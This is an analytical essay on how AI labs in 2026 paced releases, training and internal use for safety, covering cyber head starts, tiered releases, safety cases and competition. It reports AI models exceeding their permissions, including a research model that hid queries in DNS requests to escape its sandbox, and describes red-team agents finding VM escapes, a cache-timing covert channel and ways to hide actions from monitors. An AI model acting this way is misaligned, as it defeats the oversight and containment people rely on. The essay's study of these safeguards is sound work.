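If defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every two months, a head start of one month leaves 71 per cent of the flaws open when attackers arrive, four months leaves 25 per cent, and eight months leaves 6 per cent. Most of the benefit therefore comes in the first few months. In practice, some flaws are repaired much faster than others. A browser maker can send a repair to most of its users within days, while a hospital may keep running an old scanner for years. Publishing a repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone who hasn't installed the repair in more danger. A lab that can give early access to only a few organisations should probably start with those whose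 repairs reach the most people automatically.

Competing models limit how long a lab's head start can last. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that the best American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. By these estimates, restricting a model for a year would typically provide only a few months of protection.

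Restricting access for those months can still be worthwhile. But once an open model has the same ability, attackers can use it, and keeping the closed model from small defenders mostly hurts the defenders. The lab should then widen access for defence, after checking that the open model is as good, because two models with equal scores on a test of exploits may differ a great deal in cost or in how often they fail on a real network.

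### Using a model that nobody else can

Neither argument works well for a model that only the lab uses. The public learns nothing from it, and outside defenders can't use it to repair anything. The lab's researchers may work faster with it, which would make the next public model a bigger jump. Axios reported that Anthropic was not slowing development broadly when it decided not to release Model 2. In late November, *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article republished by Freedom Bunker, cited unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more capable than their products. That is weak evidence by itself, though METR's account of Anthropic's internal models suggests the same thing.

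A lab can also reduce the problem by limiting its own use of a model. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.

A lab can also publish what a model has found without releasing the model. On 30 November, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had helped develop a new algorithm related to lattice-based cryptography, the mathematics behind two major standards for protecting data from future quantum computers. Business Standard reports that the finding lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in aspects of those standards, but that Anthropic and independent cryptographers saw no practical threat to current systems. Cryptographers now have early warning without having needed access to the models. This approach works for a result that fits in a paper, but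 it would be much harder with thousands of flaws in different companies' software.

### Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. It considered the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws too dangerous for general release, so until June it limited models of this class to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. By then it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei counts this as a four-month delay and wrote, in the post Constantin quotes, that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

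Tech Trenches notes that at least one unauthorised group got past the restriction and reached Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the model. This breach is less serious than stealing the weights, since a company can close an account.

On 9 June Anthropic ended the wait by releasing two versions. Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model with stronger safeguards, went to the general public, and Claude Mythos 5 went to customers whom Anthropic trusted with more of the model's abilities. Anthropic justified the difference in the models' system card, where it judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic used the same arrangement on 9 November for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, restricting Mythos to vetted organisations.

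A company can release a model with filters to the public and a less restricted version to vetted customers. This gives most customers a strong model before every danger is resolved. But anyone who bypasses the filters may gain access to many of the capabilities the company meant to reserve for vetted customers.

A government may also overrule a lab's decision to release a model. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. The commentary distinguishes this from a planned pause, which would take effect before release. Withdrawing a model after release is more disruptive because customers may have built products on it. Withdrawal also can't undo an exploit that the model has already written.

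By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws. That gave defenders about six months from April, somewhat longer than Epoch's average gap. At the repair rate in the earlier example, one flaw in eight would still have been unrepaired. Anthropic made the comparison itself, and it competes with Chinese developers and wants strict controls on chip exports to China, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

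### Anthropic's hold on new general releases

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which delayed some launches. The company had found that its misuse classifiers, a kind of filter, were not yet good enough for more capable models, and the pause is to last until it improves them. Johnson (2026) quotes the passage in full in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

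The pause on releases is a separate decision from the six-week delay in pretraining, though the same article and several headlines that day conflate the two. The delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, while the pause keeps finished models from the general public. The six-week figure therefore doesn't indicate how long the pause will last, and Amodei gives neither an end date nor a score that the classifiers have to reach. Anthropic will judge for itself when the classifiers are ready. Since the pause covers general release, it seems to leave the company free to give new models to vetted customers.

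Anthropic has also continued to sell recent models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept updating Mythos and Fable in the preceding months. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before the essay, so either the pause began after that launch or it applies only to stronger models. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. At the time, Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC, "We called for pacing, not pausing."

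Tech Trenches objects that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. This is a fair complaint about how the announcement sounded but a weaker one about safety, since the strongest models most need good filters. Anthropic could answer it by publishing how many hours outside experts now need to get past the classifiers, and the minimum it would require before releasing the next model.

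### GPT-6 Astra from warning to rollout

OpenAI released Astra to its first customers 27 days after the first public warning about the model. On 7 August, the company announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating. It then paused internal work on the model that did not meet its new, stricter controls. When it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it said that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities.

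Two days later OpenAI began giving Astra to a limited set of organisations. It planned to offer paying ChatGPT users and developers a version that refuses advanced hacking requests within days. It also plans to widen access later and loosen the hacking restrictions, which have no fixed end date, through a programme called Daybreak.

The table lists each result with the decision that followed. OpenAI did not publish what would have changed its decisions, so the last two columns are judgements about what would have been good reasons to decide differently.

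| What OpenAI found | What it decided | Evidence for wider access | Evidence for narrower access |
|---|---|---|---|
| It could not rule out Critical hacking ability | Stop internal work that did not meet stricter controls | Repeated failures against well-protected systems, with experts trying hard to help the model | An attack on a real outside system during testing |
| Astra built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system | Block advanced hacking for the public and give full abilities to a few testers | An open model with the same skills, or several months of repairs by software makers | A cheap jailbreak that works on most hacking requests |
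| Astra seldom exceeded its permissions in OpenAI's own tests | Release its other abilities generally | Similar results from outsiders who had weeks and could see its reasoning | Frequent unauthorised actions during ordinary work with the filters on |

The release plan fits the evidence fairly well. Most of the alarming results were about hacking, and holding back the whole model would have kept it from people who wanted help with accounting or chemistry homework. Blocking one ability affected those users less, but it made the plan depend heavily on the filter, which has to recognise a dangerous request even when someone has broken it into innocent-looking pieces.

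The evidence in the last row was the least settled when OpenAI launched the model. OpenAI already knew that Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, and that Apollo Research doubted its own reassuring results. These findings came from tests with hacking tasks, weak instructions or signs that the model knew it was being tested, so they didn't clearly justify keeping Astra from ordinary customers, though they were reason enough to release it first to a few organisations that could report odd behaviour. A few days of limited release is very little time to learn from rare failures.

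The gap between rating and rollout was also short, at two days. OpenAI must have designed the public restrictions before it finished the rating, which is sensible preparation, but outsiders had no real chance to challenge the rating or test whether the restrictions matched it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 28 September, less than four weeks after the Astra launch, OpenAI halted the rollout of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, and shelved the public release planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the decision to safety concerns among OpenAI's researchers. In internal tests, the model had sometimes done things its instructions did not authorise.

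Vetting customers would not have solved this problem. A bank with excellent security and honest staff can still give an agent a harmless job and find that it has changed settings it wasn't authorized to change. Trusted customers may be more exposed, because they tend to connect a model to more valuable systems. If a model takes an unauthorized action in one task out of 1,000 and a company gives it 10,000 tasks a day, the company has about ten incidents a day to find. Filters on users' requests don't help much either, since nothing is wrong with the requests. The lab has to retrain the model, contain it better or not release it.

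OpenAI also gave up less by holding back GPT-6.1 Astra than it would have by holding back Astra, because customers already had a strong model released only weeks before. That makes the decision weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the model were its only answer to a competitor, though it doesn't make the decision less sound.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first, as Business Today reported in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (October 2026). Restricting access can be a safety measure, but companies also do this when they are short of computing power or want a few customers to find bugs. Outsiders would need to know which test result led to the restriction, and what would end it, to count it as a safety decision. Freedom Bunker reports that Google rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so if caution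 was the reason for restricting Argon, it did not delay the Gemini 4 family for long.

### What withholding costs

Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter described in its prospectus came from models less than six months old. If a model sells well for only about six months before something better replaces it, a lab that holds it back for four of those months loses two thirds of the model's strongest sales period. The loss is smaller if the lab can delay its later models by the same amount, but competitors would have to wait too.

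*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month. If a new model would have added 10 per cent to that, keeping it off the market for four months costs the company roughly $2.2 billion in revenue. The 10 per cent is a guess. Some customers would keep paying for the older model, and others might leave for a rival and not come back.

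Anthropic also has to pay for the chips and servers it rents, whether or not it has a new model to sell. It has committed at least $417 billion to them since late 2025. It warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that do not accept similar limits. Pauses in training could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

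Companies list nearly everything that could go wrong in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings aren't estimates of what a delay has cost. Mowshowitz, by contrast, thinks Anthropic uses the document to play down its willingness to accept real losses for safety, so that it sounds like a normal company. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that as a public benefit corporation it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors can therefore accept a loss for safety, but the duty to balance these interests doesn't specify how large a loss to accept.

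Investors did not seem alarmed by Amodei's November announcement. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent at the opening, and according to WPXI they closed 15.9 per cent higher. These gains do not show that delay costs a company nothing. Tech Trenches points out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy them. Anthropic had also disclosed in October a training delay of more than a month, so investors already knew part of the bad news.

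OpenAI said that its September pause, which covered training and evaluation of most of its capable models, hurt its competitive position. It wants common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test and secure their systems don't lose out to faster rivals. Such standards would ease the competitive disadvantage of a delay, but customers would still have to wait for the better model.

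### Less time to test

Pressure to release a model can shorten its safety tests even if no one decides to skip them. In February 2025, days before Anthropic was due to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, senior safety staff warned that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $60 billion, and competitors were rushing out their own models. Bloomberg Businessweek reports that the testers offered to stay up all night to finish within 72 hours. Amodei told them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job."

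Anthropic's safety staff offered to hurry their assessment of the model, but Amodei, the chief executive, turned them down. They took almost a week and found the model less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it slightly late. Amodei called the delay "painful". He seems to have made the right choice, particularly since the offer came from the safety staff themselves. But the safeguard depended on his refusal, and it would fail under a chief executive who accepted such an offer.

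OpenAI's testing time appears to have shrunk more. The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Criddle, 2025) that staff and outside groups recently had only days to evaluate new models, down from several months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. Automation helps with existing tests, but, as Apollo Research's three days with Astra showed, it doesn't replace the time people need to follow up a strange result.

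Anthropic acknowledged to investors that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The newsletter thezvi says that all the major labs already test models before release, but that this doesn't make the tests binding. A lab could make its own tests binding by setting the minimum testing time, and the results that would stop a launch, before it tells customers or investors when to expect the model. Once it has announced a date, each extra week of testing looks like a delay that the testers have to justify.

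## Deciding when to delay training or internal use

Rules about releases can't stop an agent from escaping during training or an unreleased model from helping to write its successor. In 2026 the labs began to restrict training and internal use. OpenAI said in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Labs also depend on these models more than they did. OpenAI says its typical researcher used coding agents only modestly at the start of the year but was using more than $600 worth of model time a day by mid-August. The company has since rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement, according to the Spanish-language technology site Diario TI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes the company's fear that as AI does more of the research, people may struggle to follow or direct it and lose practical control.

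*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published by OpenAI on 20 July 2026, describes a case in which the company paused its own employees' access to a model. The model was trained to work for long periods, and a limited group of employees was trying it out when it failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed. OpenAI restored limited access only after staff had turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added a monitor that looks at a whole sequence of actions instead of one at a time.

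The company sees this as a reason to put models into use gradually. That seems right for failures that are mild at first, but employees found these failures only by using the model on real work. A worse failure could have caused harm before anyone paused anything.

### What Anthropic promised about pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle, and to wait until the safeguards caught up. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes the levels used to decide this. A model at level 2 might give instructions for a biological weapon, but not reliably, or in no more detail than a web search. A model at level 3 could significantly help someone with basic technical knowledge make or use one. Before releasing a level 3 model, Anthropic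 had to protect it better against theft and block the dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so immediately, it had to weaken the model, postpone the launch or find some other stopgap.

None of this depended on what other companies did until version 3 of the policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic must now delay development and deployment only while it has a significant lead over its competitors, and only as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. In place of the old pledge, the company publishes Risk Reports and plans for future safeguards. The revision of 8 July 2026 keeps the reports.

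If Anthropic were two months ahead of its closest competitor and needed six months to build a safeguard, the old policy would have required it to wait all six months. Version 3 would require it to wait only two, after which it could continue with the safeguard a third finished. If it were level with a competitor, it wouldn't have to wait at all. The best American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the new rule is unlikely to require a long delay.

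Anthropic made the change because a lab that stops alone may not make the world much safer if an equally capable rival carries on. But the rule now requires the least of Anthropic when the race is closest, which is also when every lab has the most reason to cut corners. If all the labs adopted it, only the leader would ever have to stop, and only until the lab in second place caught up. Anthropic also has to estimate its lead without seeing what its rivals have trained but not released. OpenAI complained in November that it too makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards.

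### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during the development of Critical models, whatever the company plans to do with them. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow work on GPT-6 Astra for this reason, although Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. But the rule applies only after tests suggest that a model may be Critical. In September OpenAI proposed a check for every frontier reinforcement learning run, whatever the model's rating.

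The check is a safety case, a type of document engineers already write for aircraft and nuclear plants. Anthropic has adopted the UK AI Safety Institute's definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Ideally, the argument sets an upper limit on the probability that training or deploying the model causes a catastrophe. Anthropic's researchers expect that a full safety case for an AI model could run to hundreds of pages.

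The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* sets out what OpenAI thinks the case for a training run should cover:

- **Alignment training.** Staff and AI agents clean the training tasks, so that the model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. Graders penalise attempts to exploit the environment but can't see the model's written reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise it. The developer tracks how often the model recognises a test and sets a level at which training has to stop.
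- **Containment.** Partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox and every service the model could touch, so that staff can close the gaps before training goes further.
- **Monitoring.** A live system watches for misaligned actions, calls a person on duty and pauses the run automatically. It stores the agents' records in a form that nobody, including the agents, can alter later.

A rough calculation shows what such a case has to establish. Suppose a run includes 10 million tasks, the model tries to break out in one task in 1,000, the sandbox fails against one attempt in 1,000, and the monitor stops 95 per cent of the escapes in time. The expected number of harmful escapes is

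10,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5,

which means about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. That is probably too high to accept, even though each layer of protection sounds strong. Multiplying the numbers also assumes that a model good enough to get out of the sandbox is no better than others at avoiding the monitor. If the monitor stops only half of the models that get out, OpenAI should expect five harmful escapes per run. The hardest part of a safety case is therefore likely to be showing that the protections won't fail together.

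OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in September and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. The proposal covers reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment. By late October the company was using safety cases to decide whether frontier training could proceed, and on 18 November it described them as a process it had introduced. Its Safety Advisory Group "may" review safety decisions at each stage, wording that would allow OpenAI to make some decisions without the group's review.

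Sam Altman went further in public, telling the United Nations Security Council in September that developers should not train AI systems unless they can make a strong case that people will stay in control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, expresses doubt that OpenAI's safety cases would be enough but describes a full version as far better than present practice. As long as OpenAI writes and approves its own safety cases, much depends on whether outsiders can read them and look for missing arguments.

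### OpenAI's pause in August

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains that the company had also stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any job that could execute code or reach the internet through a tool. It later set up a more restricted way to run code and approved jobs individually. Many jobs were still waiting on 18 August for staff to move them to safer environments, and OpenAI gave priority to safety research.

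OpenAI used the time to improve isolation and extend its monitoring. Small classifiers now read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they should pause the activity.

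OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It first trained and tested on a smaller scale to see how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. Small runs are useful for finding faults in a sandbox or a monitor, but less useful for predicting behaviour that appears only after much more training, so a lab needs to keep checking during the large run.

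Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that it "incurred great cost" in making these changes. Experts told the magazine that the computing for the break-in investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, and the delay to its research probably cost far more. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment research, told Time, "We are very far from everything running back to normal", according to the news site Forkast.

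### The escape on 20 September

The new safeguards soon failed in part. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026) describes how a research model got around them on 20 September while trying to identify the author of a blog post from clues. Its search tool gave no useful results, and it failed to reach search engines directly. It then found that the sandbox passed on requests to the domain name system (DNS), which turns website names into addresses. The model hid questions in those requests to send them to a public chatbot.

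The monitor noticed in less than 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case soon afterwards. The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and somebody had to cancel it by hand about two and a half hours later. Detection had improved greatly since May, when OpenAI needed eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and the main weakness was now in stopping the run. The delay mattered little for a question about a blog post, but a model skilled at hacking could do a great deal in that time.

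OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and said it would not resume training this particular model. GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release the company cancelled a week later, was a separate case. OpenAI hopes to train new versions of Astra from the same base model, so cancelling the release did not waste the pretraining. The pause in training lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and ended on 1 October.

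During those days, OpenAI had teams of agents, built on its best hacking models, look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown software flaws, escapes from virtual machines (simulated computers meant to keep a program away from the real one), and a way for isolated agents to signal to each other by changing data in a processor's memory cache and timing how long it took to load. OpenAI had left some services connected to the outside, such as those for logging and identity checks. The company says in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* that its agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of them.

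OpenAI repaired what the agents found before it restarted. The agents hadn't found a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors, which the company counts as evidence that its protections work. This is fairly good evidence about models like these agents, but a stronger model may find what they missed. OpenAI seems to accept this. Its statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), says that it has reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks of this kind and made them part of its safety cases for training.

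The pause has ended, but OpenAI still trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. They can still learn to browse and search in an "offline world" of stored web pages. OpenAI will keep this restriction until better safeguards justify wider access, but it didn't say what those improvements would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

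Outsiders have confirmed little of the repair work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in the year found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. OpenAI told the two groups it had since patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes by 22 October.

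### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also stopped some training in August, pausing its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An environment is a set of tasks together with the tools and the grader, so a lab can pause the dangerous ones and keep training the model on others. This may be the training delay of more than a month that Anthropic disclosed to investors in October.

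The delay Dario Amodei announced on 30 November comes at an earlier stage. Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November but moved the start to January, at least six weeks later. The company had raised the standard it wants to meet before training, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents" or a credible concern about one, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

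Mathur says Anthropic is taking other steps in the meantime, besides moving staff to safety work. It has built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, to make the weights harder to steal, and plans to move more of its research into similar clusters to protect its methods. It is also improving its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Before using important new algorithms, it is checking whether they would make a model less safe or harder to monitor.

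Some safety work has to be done before pretraining. Engineers can't remove a document from a model's training data after the model has learned from it, and changing an architecture that turns out to hide the model's reasoning could mean restarting training. A delay before pretraining can therefore make possible some protections that an equally long delay later could not.

The more than 18,000 security issues that Anthropic has fixed are harder to interpret. Amodei says AI is uncovering flaws on this scale throughout the industry, so the total isn't evidence that Anthropic is unusually careless. But fixing them doesn't guarantee that the company is secure. If its search found 90 per cent of the issues, about 2,000 remain, and a thief may need only a few that work together. Anthropic could tell outsiders more by reporting how many of the flaws were severe and whether a hired team of attackers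 can still reach the model weights.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also announced that after it trains a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using the model in research meant to make later models more capable, Lotz reports. It can use the model for safety and alignment research during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models that are much more capable than earlier ones, with the same exception, and would let a qualified government agency extend it. According to Diario TI, he admits that Anthropic's wait is much shorter and presents the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

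The wait gives testers some time with a model before it starts to change the company's research. Fourteen days would have been a big improvement on the three that Apollo Research had with Astra. But a fixed wait ends on a set date whatever the testers find, so it protects people only if a bad result can extend it. Someone also has to decide whether a new model advances the frontier, and whether the exception covers a tool that one team builds for safety research and another uses to train models faster.

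### What a delay buys

At a doubling time of d, capability grows during a delay of t by

2^(t/d) − 1.

The table uses a doubling time of four months, which Anthropic has cited according to a summary from Fudan University, and a slower one of seven months for comparison. The percentages refer to the length of task that models can complete.

| Delay | Length | Most growth held back if capability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 7 months |
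|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 6% | 4% |
| OpenAI's August pause, or Anthropic's wait before using a new model | 14 days | 8% | 5% |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 6 weeks | 27% | 15% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, shortest | 60 days | 41% | 22% |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait, longest | 90 days | 67% | 34% |

At the faster rate, growth while a lab builds a safeguard that takes 12 months would be eightfold. A six-week delay would reduce that to about 6.3-fold at best. That helps, but the lab would need five such delays to bring the growth below 2.5-fold.

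The true effect of a delay is smaller than these figures, which are calculated as if all progress stopped. While Anthropic waits to start pretraining, its researchers can keep improving the training methods and testing them on small models, which will benefit the run that begins in January. If half of the growth comes from work that continues, a six-week delay holds back about 13 per cent instead of 27. New chips may also arrive during the delay. With 30 per cent more computing power, a 13-week run would take ten weeks, and the three weeks saved would recover half of the delay.

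The discount is larger still for the 14-day wait. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those two weeks with the previous model's help, so they lose only the extra speed the new model would have given. If the new model would have made research 10 per cent faster, they lose 1.4 days of progress, or less than 1 per cent of growth. Even a 90-day wait would hold back only about 5 per cent.

However, waiting loses more progress when the model is more useful. If a new model made research three times as fast as its predecessor did, a two-week wait would lose four weeks of progress at the old pace, about 17 per cent. The wait also limits how often one model can help build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, and a 90-day wait only four. A waiting period therefore slows research little now and would matter most if recursive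 self-improvement began to run away. Twenty-six generations a year would hardly be a limit then, which is a good argument for Amodei's longer figure.

### Too short, or for show?

Critics were already accusing the labs of posturing in July, when more than 1,100 of their employees, including Amodei, signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the complaints, including accusations of virtue signalling and of seeking rules that favour the leading companies. Some critics asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

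*The Price of Safety Claims* (2026), a post on a personal blog, argues that labs used to publicise a frightening ability and then delay a launch by two weeks, which looked like showing off. It takes OpenAI's August announcement more seriously because the company had stopped training runs and left a great deal of computing work waiting.

The Washington Post noted in the autumn that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown. According to Diario TI, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that Anthropic's lobbying aims for minimal oversight regardless of what its essays say. Global News attributes the gap between Anthropic's 14 days and Amodei's 60 to 90 days partly to investor pressure for new models.

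Amodei says that even a 14-day wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also considers six weeks a substantial delay in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He has a point, since six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. Scripps News quotes him as saying that holding back models has led to "costly delays", and OpenAI says its September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Altman told Time that getting safety right matters more than any company's momentum.

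The companies' claims about cost are plausible, but an expensive delay can still be too short. The calculation above suggests that all of these delays are short compared with the year that a difficult safeguard may take. They make most sense when a lab needs time to fix a particular problem. OpenAI's September pause is the best example, because the company had a known weakness to fix and a way to search for others, and some of the results are public. While testing its defences, OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

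Anthropic's November delay is harder to judge because outsiders cannot see when a pretraining run would otherwise have started. Evaluators working inside the company could confirm the original date and the standard it has set for restarting. Acting before an incident is better practice than waiting for one, and it addresses the complaint that labs only repair what has already failed. But competitors have little reason to follow a company that says nothing went wrong. Anthropic's actions in January will be more informative than its announcement, particularly if the work is unfinished and a competitor has just released a better model.

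## Slowing down while competitors continue

If one lab delays its next model and its competitors don't, the world may get an equally capable model almost as soon, from a company that took less care. How serious this objection is depends largely on the lab's lead. If the lab waits w weeks and is g weeks ahead of its nearest rival, it postpones the day on which anyone first reaches a given capability by

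min(w, g),

the smaller of the two numbers. A lab eight weeks ahead that waits six still gets there first, so the frontier moves back by the full six weeks. A lab two weeks ahead that waits six moves it back by only two, because its rival then takes the lead.

The second lab may still have good reasons to wait the other four weeks. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an OpenAI experiment, and better containment would have reduced that risk whichever company was ahead. The objection is stronger for misuse, since criminals can use whichever model reaches them first. It is also strong for recursive self-improvement, where a careless lab that got ahead might stay ahead.

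The formula assumes that the rival moves at the same speed whatever the leader does. A rival might work faster if it saw a chance to overtake. It might also slow down, because followers learn from the leader, for example through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

### How large the leads are

Dario Amodei thinks the best American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker, he also thinks they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. Epoch AI estimates that openly available models trail closed ones by about four months on average.

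All of these numbers are rough. Amodei's are a competitor's impressions, and nobody outside the labs knows how good the unreleased models are. A rival can also be three months behind overall but equally capable at hacking.

How long a pause could delay the frontier depends on who waits. One American lab acting alone can delay it by a few months at most, and not at all if a rival is level with it. If all the American labs waited together, the delay would depend on their lead over China. The AI Futures Project thinks that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of its progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. If the American lead is four to eight months, taking a year to close it would mean that Chinese developers were progressing at only one to two thirds of their present speed.

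Any part of a country's lead used for one delay is not available for the next, though. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, four six-week delays would shorten the American labs' lead by more than five months.

### The race to the top

Anthropic argues that a careful lab can change what its rivals do, which Amodei calls the "race to the top". In his November essay, he says that a successful company can show that a responsible practice is possible, and that market pressure then leads others to copy it. He says he does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. The pressure comes from recruits, who tell the companies they turned down why they preferred Anthropic, and sometimes from customers and the media. Rivals can also adopt safety methods that Anthropic has published, and the public can use its detailed risk analyses to judge the whole industry.

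The evidence is mostly Amodei's own experience. He says that recruits' comments nearly always work, but he doesn't name the practices or companies. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea but points out in thezvi that someone who wants a job at Anthropic has a reason to praise its practices, so other companies may overestimate how much recruits care about those practices.

The clearest public example is from September 2026, when Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with access much like an employee's, and Sam Altman quickly promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI has also taken more disruptive steps. According to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*, its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security drive. The pause came after OpenAI's own agents had attacked another company,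 so Anthropic's example may have had little to do with it.

In February 2026, however, Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise to pause when its safeguards fell behind, because a rival might continue. The race to the top probably works best for practices that take little time, and a lab's example will not be enough to get rivals to copy a long delay.

Mowshowitz's main objection is that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages other companies to go faster. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that a leading company has more influence over others but also accelerates the field, and that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. The tension grew this autumn. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had said a few weeks earlier that it met its own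 threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

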